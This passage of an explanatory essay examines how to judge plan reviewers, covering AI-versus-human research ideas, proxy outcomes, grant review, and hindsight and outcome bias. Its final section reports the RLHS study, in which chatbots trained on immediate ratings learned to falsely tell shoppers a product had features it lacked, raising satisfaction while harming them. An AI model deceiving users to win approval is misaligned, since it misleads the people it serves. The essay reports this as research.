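The AI ideas initially scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores later fell significantly more on all four. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but the difference is not significant on any measure when each idea counts once. Treating all 181 reviews as independent makes the difference significant on some measures, but the reviews are not independent because four or five people reviewed each paper.

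Ideas' scores before the work correlated only weakly with their scores afterwards, with correlations from −0.32 to 0.21 within the two groups. But the samples are too small to conclude that the early scores were useless. The correlation for the overall score of human ideas was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.32 to 0.57.

The bigger difficulty is that the final measure is another set of reviewers' scores. The effectiveness score comes closest to an objective result, since reviewers had to say whether the method beat established alternatives in the experiments. Novelty and excitement are still matters of opinion even after the work is done. Random disagreement among reviewers also lowers the correlation between proposal scores and paper scores, even if good proposals do lead to good papers. Reviewers also had more to criticise the second time, such as missing comparisons and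 badly chosen measures, some of which may have been the fault of the person who did the work. They did at least rate the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

Si and colleagues excluded one more project because the participant found the assigned idea too vague to carry out. This exclusion makes sense in a comparison of finished papers, but in a study of reviewers it would remove a plan with an unusually clear flaw.

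### Regression to the mean

An unusually high score tends to be followed by one closer to the average, because high scores are usually partly due to luck. This effect, called regression to the mean, could make the AI ideas' scores fall further simply because they started higher.

Regression to the mean would have its largest effect if the first scores contained no information about the second. The two groups would then, on average, end up level. The average effectiveness score for all 43 ideas fell from 5.49 to 4.42, so complete regression would have lowered the AI ideas by 1.59 points and the human ideas by 0.42, a difference of 1.17. The AI ideas actually fell by 1.88 and the human ideas by 0.05, a difference of 1.83. Regression could therefore explain up to 64% of the observed difference for effectiveness, 83% for novelty, 68% for excitement and 58% for the overall score. The remainder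 is the human ideas' final lead, which could be chance. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the AI ideas' early lead, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

However, luck in individual reviews probably can't explain all of that early lead. Si and colleagues did not select the AI ideas for their high scores, and lucky and unlucky reviews should mostly cancel out across 24 ideas. Luck may have played some part in which ideas people carried out. Si and colleagues describe the AI ideas in the earlier study's full set as significantly more novel, with higher averages for excitement and expected effectiveness, while the 24 in this study had a significant lead on every measure.

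It seems more likely that the AI proposals' initial lead came from something reviewers consistently liked, but that didn't help once the work began, than from luck. One reviewer was excited by a proposal because it included a study with native speakers of different languages, but the participant carrying it out replaced the study with automatic scoring. The same kind of change affected six AI ideas and no human ones, though leaving those six out did not alter the conclusions. Other reviewers wrote that they were assuming the experiments would succeed. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking new reviewers to score the original proposals. The lead would shrink if it came from luck, but not if reviewers share a taste for that kind of proposal.

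### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used test results as the outcome instead of reviewers' scores. The study took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, and asked which of the two had done better on most of the paper's tests. Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs in their own research areas. Five experts judged each pair, and each took about nine minutes per pair. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below chance. An AI system was right 64.4% of the time. It combined GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that the researchers had trained on 6,000 other pairs, with a tool for searching older papers.

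The system judged 29 of the 45 pairs correctly and the experts 22, a gap that Wen and colleagues call a large margin. If the system's and the experts' successes were unrelated, a gap at least that big would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' accuracy to 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their answers to these same 45 pairs, so that figure is biased upward. The system's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is a much firmer result, but no experts attempted the full set.

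The scoring rules were also stricter for the models than for the experts. A model saw each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if it picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed independently each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%. Wen and colleagues say that models without special training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing, but a score of around 50% under this rule may reflect some ability.

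Experts did just as badly at predicting the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something, such as a web page, to different users at random. Both versions run, so the company can measure how the rejected one performed. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the results of 50 tests and were right 48.5% of the time. When they were highly confident, they were right 49.3% of the time. They agreed with one another far more than with the results.

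Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) followed up the work of Wen and colleagues in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, which covers only models. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, using the same strict rule about order. The trained model was right on 77.1% of their test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, also from 2025, which had no such training.

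It is unclear how much of this is forecasting, because the training and test ideas came from the same period and mostly from the same leaderboards, so the model could have learned what sort of method tended to win on each. On leaderboards outside language processing, none of the trained versions scored above 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The best trained version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored without training, but Wen and colleagues' own trained system had reached 77% on a slightly smaller version of that set. Both studies draw on published results, so they omit failed ideas that were never published.

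### Crowdfunding projects

A model cannot have already seen the answers to a test on events that have not happened yet. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran such a test in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, using 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They collected and filed all the predictions in late October and early November 2025, while the projects were still raising money. The public version of the paper is a draft marked not to be cited without permission, and its figures may change. Two of the researchers' universities have publicised the main result, in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* and NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*.

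About 20 AI models, 346 managers and three investors predicted which of 30 projects would raise the most money, which is only a proxy for whether a venture succeeds. They all worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words that left out how much each project had raised so far. Each model compared every possible pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons. Each manager made three comparisons, and Csaszar and colleagues combined the managers' comparisons into a single ranking. The investors, who were current MBA students or recent MBA graduates, ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera.

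Csaszar and colleagues scored predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the actual order, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The managers' ranking scored 0.19, and the investors' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and some of its variants scored about 0.7. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

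The gap between the best model, Gemini, and the best investor narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of about 20 models on only 30 projects, so its score probably includes some luck and would probably be lower on new projects. In a second test on 26 other projects, without human participants, the models' correlations were somewhat lower and their order changed considerably. The average model in the first test scored 0.51, close to the best investor's 0.45. The evidence that Gemini beat the managers is much stronger (p = 0.001). The comparison may have put people at a disadvantage, though, because GPT-5 wrote the summaries and may have left out things that people would have noticed on the original pages.

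The draft is also inconsistent about how often the best investor ordered a pair correctly. The introduction gives roughly 60% and the results give 67%, compared with 79% for Gemini. The 67% figure fits a rank correlation of 0.45 better.

How well the reviewers did depends heavily on the measure. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the top one took more than a third of all the money. Csaszar and colleagues also calculated how much each reviewer's top five projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. By this measure the managers scored 85% and the investor with the best rank correlation scored 50%. The managers had put many of the mediocre projects in the wrong order, which hardly affects this measure. Someone with money to invest would have done better to follow the managers, even though their overall ranking was barely distinguishable from chance.

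The models' task was easier than the Nigerian judges' in at least two ways. The Kickstarter results came within weeks instead of three years, and no competition had already removed the weaker projects. The 0.74 therefore does not indicate how well the same models would rank YouWiN! semi-finalists.

### Ranking plans and finding flaws

In all four main studies, people judged which plans would do better, but none scored them on whether they could find a particular flaw. The two skills may be only loosely related. A judge can rank a plan highly because the product is fashionable without noticing that the budget omits the cost of a licence, and a judge who notices the omission may have no idea whether customers will want the product.

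Luck can also make a reviewer who is good at finding flaws do badly in a study of this kind. In the previous section's example, the correlation between the reviewer's rejections and the plans' failures is only about 0.14, and it would be 0.27 for a perfect reviewer. A study of 30 or 43 plans could easily miss either correlation. The Nigerian study is large enough to detect both, so its result is the most damaging of the four. If the plans there had flaws as common and as harmful as those in the example, the judges' total marks did not reflect them.

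Researchers could take the research-ideas study further in this direction, because the participants recorded every change they needed to make. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Another relied on two datasets that lacked the information about speakers that the experiment needed. Reviewers could have checked both proposals for these problems before anyone started work. Most of the 130 recorded changes were routine adjustments, but researchers could pick out the ones that corrected real flaws and check whether the original reviewers had mentioned those flaws.

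## Can early results stand in for final ones?

The results of the Nigerian competition took three years, and many plans take longer. Researchers who can't wait that long have to use a proxy outcome, an early or easily measured result used in place of the final one. For a building project, the proxy might be whether the builders met their first milestones; for a new company, the money it raised (as in the Kickstarter tournament); for a plan to improve an AI model, a gain on a standard test; and for a research grant, citations. User satisfaction is another possible proxy, though it doesn't always match real benefit. A proxy lets researchers score reviewers within months, but the scores are less reliable when the proxy is less closely linked to the final result.

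### What makes a proxy valid

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because trials that wait for patients to die or recover are slow and expensive. They call an early result used in place of the final one a surrogate end point. Common examples are tumour shrinkage and lower blood pressure.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. As Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state it, the final outcome must be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known:

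P(final result | proxy, treatment) = P(final result | proxy)

Tumour shrinkage can stand in for survival only if, among patients whose tumours have shrunk by the same amount, knowing which drug each took does not help predict who will live longer. By the same criterion, two plans with the same early results must have the same prospects, however else they differ.

An early result must do much more than correlate with a final result to stand in for it. As Fleming and DeMets wrote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Well-run building projects tend to meet their first milestone and to finish on time, so the two are correlated. But skipping the ground survey to meet the first milestone does not make a project any more likely to finish on time.

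The criterion is also hard to check, because testing it requires the final results that the proxy was meant to replace. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for medical trials, calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

### The CAST trial

The best-known failure of a proxy involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with irregular beats in the heart's lower chambers have almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications, so doctors hoped that suppressing these beats after a heart attack would save lives. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed them effectively. Regulators in the United States approved the drugs for severe cases without any trial of whether they reduced deaths, and eventually more than 200,000 people a year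 took them there.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested survival. It enrolled heart attack patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. According to Journal Watch, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

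If a reviewer had objected to giving these drugs to heart attack patients, a study that used irregular heartbeats as its proxy would have counted the objection as a false alarm, even though the drugs caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

The same proxy can work for one treatment and fail for another. Fleming and DeMets describe a pooled analysis of 50 trials in which diets and drugs lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Researchers therefore have to show that a proxy works for the kind of plan they are studying, even if it has worked before.

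### A plan with a second effect

Fleming and DeMets list several ways a surrogate can fail. The one they consider most important is that a treatment also affects the final outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate.

A water company is considering two plans. Plan 1 takes money from pipe maintenance and spends it on connecting new households. Plan 2 spends a similar amount on replacing old pipes. The company wants as many households as possible to have running water in ten years, but researchers can wait only one year, so they count new connections. In the past, each extra connection in the first year has meant 0.9 extra households with water in the tenth.

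Plan 1 adds 1,000 connections in its first year, which should be worth 900 households in the tenth. But neglected pipes will fail and cut off 1,500 households by then:

Final effect = 1,000 × 0.9 − 1,500 = −600

| | Plan 1: new connections | Plan 2: new pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on connections after one year | +1,000 | 0 |
| Effect on households with water after ten years | −600 | +1,200 |
| Reviewer A | Rejects | Approves |
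| Reviewer B | Approves | Rejects |

Reviewer A asks about the pipes, and B asks what results the company will be able to show for its money next year. If the researchers call a plan sound only if it increases connections, they will mark A wrong twice and B right twice, but the ten-year results would reverse both scores.

Connections did correlate with later supply in the past, but under plans that left the maintenance budget unchanged, whereas Plan 1 changes it.

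### Combining several early results

One remedy is to measure more things. The water company could count burst pipes as well as new connections, for example. Athey and colleagues combine early measures into a single figure called a surrogate index. Researchers take past cases in which both the early and the final results are known, and use them to work out how well each early measure predicts the final result. They then apply that formula to the people in a new experiment and compare the average prediction for those who received the treatment with the average for those who did not. In the simplest version:

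Estimated final effect = sum of (effect on each early measure × that measure's weight in the past data)

If a school wants to know whether smaller classes will increase graduation, it can measure their effects on reading and maths scores, then weight each effect by how well that score has predicted graduation.

The method depends on three assumptions. The treatment must be assigned at random, or as good as random once the researchers allow for people's recorded characteristics. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. And the link between early and final results must be the same in the past data as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability.

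Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job programme for welfare recipients, which ran as a randomised trial in the 1980s. In Riverside, one of the sites, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from results in the first few quarters, using weights estimated from data on 13,725 people at three other sites.

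| Early data used | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and its early gains faded. Someone who assumed that the gains of the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 80%, while the index came within 0.3 points of it. But with only one quarter of data, the index was further from the long-term effect than the simple early result was. Researchers without the nine-year figures would not have known that six quarters was enough. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indexes that have matched final results in earlier studies. That seems sensible for job training, but such a library is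 a long way off for most kinds of plan.

The researchers could also check the assumptions using the data they had set aside. From about five quarters on, the early measures captured nearly all of the programme's effect. Comparability failed the statistical test at six quarters, although the difference was only about one percentage point. Without assuming Prentice's criterion, the researchers could conclude from the six-quarter data only that the true effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so the programme could have helped or harmed.

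Even when a plan affects the final result only through the early one, the early result can mislead if something hidden influences both, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out. For example, good project teams hit their early milestones and also finish well. Past data will therefore make hitting early milestones look more valuable than it is, and a plan that meets them through unpaid overtime will be scored as if it had a good team.

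### How often early and late results disagree

Technology companies have more experience than almost anyone with using early results to judge later ones, because they run thousands of short experiments a year and care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. They found the simplest proxy, an early reading of the final measure itself, hard to improve on.

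In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This figure overstates how reliable early results are, because most tests show no clear effect at either point. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which also covers 200 Netflix tests, reports that an index based on early results identified only 65% of the changes that the two-month results would have supported. The two-month results did not support 21% of the changes that the index supported.

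The exceptions, where early results pointed the wrong way, are cases a careful reviewer might worry about. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another test, people who were sent fewer notifications spent less time on Facebook at first but more after a year.

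Sigerson and colleagues also explain that evidence on harmful changes is thin because companies end obviously bad experiments early. Companies therefore know less about how early losses develop than about how well early gains last. The participants expected simple proxies to work less well for new products and radical changes, which are closer to what most plan reviewers see than a small adjustment to a website. A proxy can also stop predicting the final result once people try to improve the proxy itself. For example, if users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can send everybody a notification on day 7, which increases activity that day but may not change activity on day 60.

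### The dispute over grant review

The largest body of data on proxies and reviewers comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research. Panels of scientists score each application, and the NIH converts the scores to percentiles, where 0 is best. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 funded grants with the publications, citations and patents that followed. Among similar applicants, grants that scored one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

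Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They included only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

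The two analyses largely agree about the data. Before adjusting for the applicant or the field, Li and Agha found that grants scored one standard deviation worse received about 19% fewer citations. That is about 54 citations for the average grant, but the standard deviation of citations was 574, so the correlation is only about 0.09. The figure Fang and colleagues report also implies a correlation of about 0.09. A correlation this small is easy to detect across 100,000 grants, but it is nearly useless for predicting how any one grant will turn out. Researchers would need the results of roughly 1,000 grants scored by a single reviewer to show that she did better than chance.

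Both analyses include only funded grants, so they don't show that panels are bad at judging applications in general. The scores of Li and Agha's grants had a standard deviation of about 10 points, compared with about 29 for percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. By the previous section's formula for screening, a correlation of 0.09 among funded grants would correspond to about 0.26 among all applications. But the formula assumes that a one-point difference in score predicts the same difference in results at every level, which apparently isn't true. Under that assumption, the correlation should have fallen to about 0.05 when Fang and colleagues cut the range of scores almost in half, but it barely changed. Li and Agha found that the relationship was steepest among the best scores. Neither analysis can show how well panels reject bad applications, which is the skill closest to finding flaws.

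The choice of proxy matters too. Li and Agha found that a score one standard deviation worse went with:

- 7% fewer publications
- 15% fewer citations
- 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%
- no discernible difference in the number of papers in the least-cited fifth

The panels look fairly perceptive when judged by rare hits, but they seem to add nothing to what the applicants' records already showed when judged by weak papers. A study that used only one of these measures could reach either conclusion, depending on which it used.

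Reputation may also raise both scores and citations. When Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, the drop in citations shrank from 20% to 15%, so part of the panels' apparent foresight came from track records that anyone could have read on a CV. Citations also leave out much of what the NIH is meant to achieve. Li and Agha would have preferred to link grants to health and survival, but considered this too difficult.

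### Which reviewers proxies favour

Proxies tend to favour reviewers who object to quick, visible faults over those who see slow or rare harms. Suppose that 100 of 500 plans are flawed. In 60 of these the fault shows up in the early results, and in the other 40 it appears only later. Both reviewers wrongly reject 40 of the 400 sound plans. Reviewer C is good at spotting the quick faults and D at spotting the slow ones:

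| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Quick faults caught (of 60) | 48 | 24 |
| Slow faults caught (of 40) | 4 | 32 |
| True detection rate | 52% | 56% |
| True false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate by the proxy | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate by the proxy | 10% | 16% |

Reviewer D is slightly better than reviewer C, but scoring them against early results makes C look twice as good at catching flaws. It also counts 32 flaws that D caught correctly as false alarms, because those flaws are slow to appear. Scoring more plans would not help, because the error comes from treating early results as the correct answers.

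Rare harms have the same effect. The archive's riverside basement from the first section has a 95% chance of still being dry after one year, and if it is, the proxy will count an objection to the move as a false alarm. Plans whose drawbacks appear before their benefits cause the opposite error, because reviewers get credit for rejecting plans that would have turned out well.

Researchers can reduce the bias by asking reviewers to state, with each objection, what harm they expect and when. They can then use the proxy to score only the objections it could have confirmed by the time they checked it. The resulting score measures skill at finding faults that show up early, and a study should describe it that way. To learn about faults that show up later, researchers have to follow at least some plans to the end. Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought that even a few long experiments could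 be worth running, because researchers can't validate a proxy without any.

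## Can a plan be judged fairly once its outcome is known?

Researchers who can follow plans to the end don't have to treat every failure as a flaw. They can show judges the plan and its result, and ask whether the plan was flawed and whether the reviewer should have noticed. Sensible judges would allow for luck, so they would fault the plan that put the archive in a riverside basement but not the one whose archive was flooded by a burst main.

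Carrying out a plan can also expose flaws that nobody had listed, such as the non-existent dataset in the study of research ideas. But a judge who knows how a plan turned out may struggle to work out how it looked beforehand.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. The standard demonstration comes from Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. In the first of three experiments, Israeli students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One event was a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students saw only the description. Others also read a final sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact, and for three of the four groups that sentence was false. These are the average estimates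 from 100 students who read about the war:

| Outcome | Probability when students read no result | Probability when students read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across all the events. In every one, reporting an outcome raised the probability people assigned to it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

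That alone doesn't prove a bias, because people can learn something real from a result. The second experiment is harder to explain that way. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than in the first experiment. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. Guessers who knew the outcome put its probability 8.7 points higher than guessers who didn't. A judge deciding what a reviewer should have seen has a very similar task.

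Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description of the war included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.3 for those who had read no result. A judge of plans could easily make the same mistake. If a building project fails because a supplier goes bankrupt, a passing remark on page 30 of the plan that the supplier is new will look like an obvious warning.

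Researchers can't fix this by asking reviewers afterwards what they had thought. Fischhoff describes a related study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their estimates weeks or months later, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

The evidence from repeat experiments is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment, in which people try to ignore what they know. It found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. One reported only that the difference was not statistically significant, which a small sample could explain.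 Hindsight bias is probably real, but researchers shouldn't assume it will add ten points to every judgment.

### Outcome bias

A judge can know exactly how risky a plan was and still rate it lower because it went badly. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988) separated it from hindsight bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by telling participants the probability of each outcome.

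In their first experiment, 20 American students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The average rating of the decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, even though the 8% risk was the same.

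Over seven such pairs, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher on average. The students might have suspected that the physicians knew something the description left out, which would have made the result a legitimate clue to the quality of the decision. But the gap was still 0.48 points in the cases where the patient made the decision. It was largest, at more than a point, when a physician chose between two diagnostic tests that were equally good according to the figures given. There was no gap in the pair about ordering a test too inaccurate to be useful.

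*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people and an analysis plan fixed in advance, and again found higher ratings for decisions that had turned out well. In Baron and Hershey's later experiments, participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but the outcomes affected them anyway. Participants also rated a choice between gambles higher when the option not chosen turned out badly. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a plan for good reasons could be rated lower if another organisation then succeeds with it.

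An invented example shows how hindsight bias differs from outcome bias. An archive's plan leaves out a $30,000 pump that would prevent $120,000 of flood damage. The best available estimate puts the chance of a flood at 20%, so the pump would save $24,000 on average and leaving it out is reasonable. Then the basement floods. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. A judge with the same degree of hindsight bias will put the original chance at 33% and the expected damage at $40,000, so the omission will look like a flaw. A judge with outcome bias accepts the 20% and the arithmetic but marks the plan down because the collection is ruined.

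### When the result is fair evidence

Judges are sometimes right to take the result into account. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, if the judge doesn't have that information. In the earlier example, 80 of the reviewer's 800 approved plans were flawed, and so were 40 of the 184 that failed. A judge who could not read the plans should raise the probability of a flaw from 10% to 22% on hearing that a plan had failed. A judge who can see everything the reviewer saw has much less reason to do so.

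A result can also improve forecasts for later plans. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four earlier wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win the fifth, the judge can reasonably put their chances in the next one above 50%. But 50% was still a good forecast for the fifth war, because only the first four results were known when it was made.

### How the biases affect a reviewer's score

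Suppose that the judges do read the reviewer's 800 approved plans and would classify all of them correctly if they didn't know the results. Because they do know, they condemn a quarter of the sound plans that failed and excuse a quarter of the flawed plans that succeeded. (The quarter is invented.)

| Approved plans | Number | Number the judges call flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, failed | 40 | 40 |
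| Flawed, succeeded | 40 | 30 |
| Sound, failed | 144 | 36 |
| Sound, succeeded | 576 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 106 |

The judges count 106 missed flaws, but she really missed 80. She also caught 120 flaws among the plans she rejected. Nobody carried out those plans, so the judges have no outcome to influence them. If they classify those 120 flaws correctly, her measured detection rate falls from 60% to 53%.

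The error also lowers reviewers' scores when they approve sound plans. Another reviewer catches the same 120 flaws but never raises a false alarm. She approves all 800 sound plans, 160 of which fail, and the judges wrongly judge 40 of those to be flawed. Her measured detection rate is 52%, slightly lower than the first reviewer's, although she is clearly better.

Organisations often investigate only the plans that fail. The judges would then count 76 misses against the first reviewer, which is close to the true 80. But 36 of those 76 plans were sound, and the list would leave out 40 flawed plans that succeeded. Anyone who used the list to teach her what to look for would be presenting some sound plans as flawed.

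### Hiding the outcome

Telling judges to ignore the result is easy, but it did little to reduce bias in Fischhoff's second experiment. Hiding the result is safer, because a judge who doesn't know it can't be biased by it. Removing it from the file isn't enough, because someone who works in transport may already know how a well-known bypass turned out. Researchers should therefore use obscure plans or outside judges, and ask the judges whether they recognised anything.

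The choice of plans can also give the result away. If researchers send judges only failed plans, the judges will soon guess why they are reading them, so researchers should include plans that succeeded. In the example, they could send all 184 failures and a random 184 of the 616 successes, then count each success about 3.3 times, as with the weighting for randomly chosen rejected plans. Including successes would also let judges find some of the flawed plans that succeeded by luck.

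If reviewers must eventually see the result, they can at least rate the plan first. Baron and Hershey's experiment offers some indirect support for this. Each student rated both versions of a case, spaced well apart, and gave them equal ratings 46% of the time. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it regardless of the result. Committing to a rating seems to have made them harder to sway.

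Fixing the criteria in advance should help too, because it stops judges from deciding, after a supplier goes bankrupt, that every plan should have included a credit check. The criteria have to be fairly specific, because a question like "Did the plan consider the main risks?" lets judges decide afterwards which risks were the main ones.

### AI judges that don't see the execution

Developers of AI agents have started to apply two of these precautions, a hidden outcome and fixed criteria, to AI judges. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave a language model judge an agent's goal, its available tools and its first written plan, but no record of what the agent then did. They told the judge to rate whether the plan was a good strategy when written, not whether it eventually succeeded. The judge scored each plan from 0 to 3 on six fixed criteria,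 such as whether the plan covered the whole goal and whether the tools could do what the plan assumed.

These scores had almost no relation to success on 134 simulated household tasks, such as heating a tomato and putting it in the bin. Oota and colleagues report 20 correlations between plan score and task success, ranging from −0.06 to 0.18, for two agent models and five ways of planning. With 134 tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant. Only one of the 20 did, which is about as many as chance would produce.

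This doesn't show that the judge was bad at judging plans. Most average scores were between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 3, which left little variation to compare with success rates. Agents also often departed from their plans. The method with the highest success rates tried several plans and kept the best attempt, so it could succeed even when a typical plan was mediocre. But these results give no evidence that the scores measure plan quality well. Hiding the execution protects a judge from outcome bias but doesn't ensure that the judge can recognise a good plan.

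Some separate scores for "plan quality" are not blind in this way. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) also have an AI judge rate the plan separately from the agent's actions, but the judge extracts the plan from the full record of the run, so it can see what went wrong. On 59 test runs, it caught 10 of the 14 planning errors that human experts had marked, and only 37% of its flags matched a marked error. Jia and colleagues think a higher share of the flags were correct, because the experts had overlooked some real errors. But the experts had also read the full record, so hindsight could have influenced both them and the AI judge, and agreement between them would not reveal whether it had.

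Jia and colleagues also found that this judge was the least consistent of their six across repeated runs. A program that rewrote its instructions, mostly by making the criteria more detailed, raised agreement from 0.63 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Detailed criteria can evidently make a judge more consistent, but a consistent judge can still be biased.

### The case for waiting until the outcome is known

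Judging a plan before its outcome is known has its own weakness, because the judge may have only the plan author's claims to go on. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models to give responses that people rate highly. People usually give those ratings straight after the conversation, before they have acted on the advice, so they are rating their forecast of how things will turn out, and the AI's statements influence that forecast.

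Liang and colleagues distinguish two quantities:

Foresight value = the benefit the person expects, given what they believe after talking to the AI

Hindsight value = the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts, without using what the AI told the person

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely says that the cheapest one has it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as 1 if it is the cheapest product that has what the shopper needs, and as −1 if it lacks what the shopper needs. A suitable product that costs more scores less than 1, and buying nothing scores 0. If the shopper is 90% sure that the chatbot is right, buying the television has a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Its hindsight value is −1, because the television doesn't have 8K. If the chatbot is trained to increase the foresight value, it can gain by lying.

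In their main experiment, a simulated marketplace, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, but the shopper had to ask about the features. A larger language model played the shopper, chose whether to buy, and rated the service. When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings given before the shopper learned what the product was like, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell. One chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. When they trained the same model on ratings given after the shopper had learned whether the purchase met its needs, average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but average benefit rose to 0.18.

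They also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios. Each person rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether the product met the requirement (people who bought nothing learned nothing new):

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
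| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
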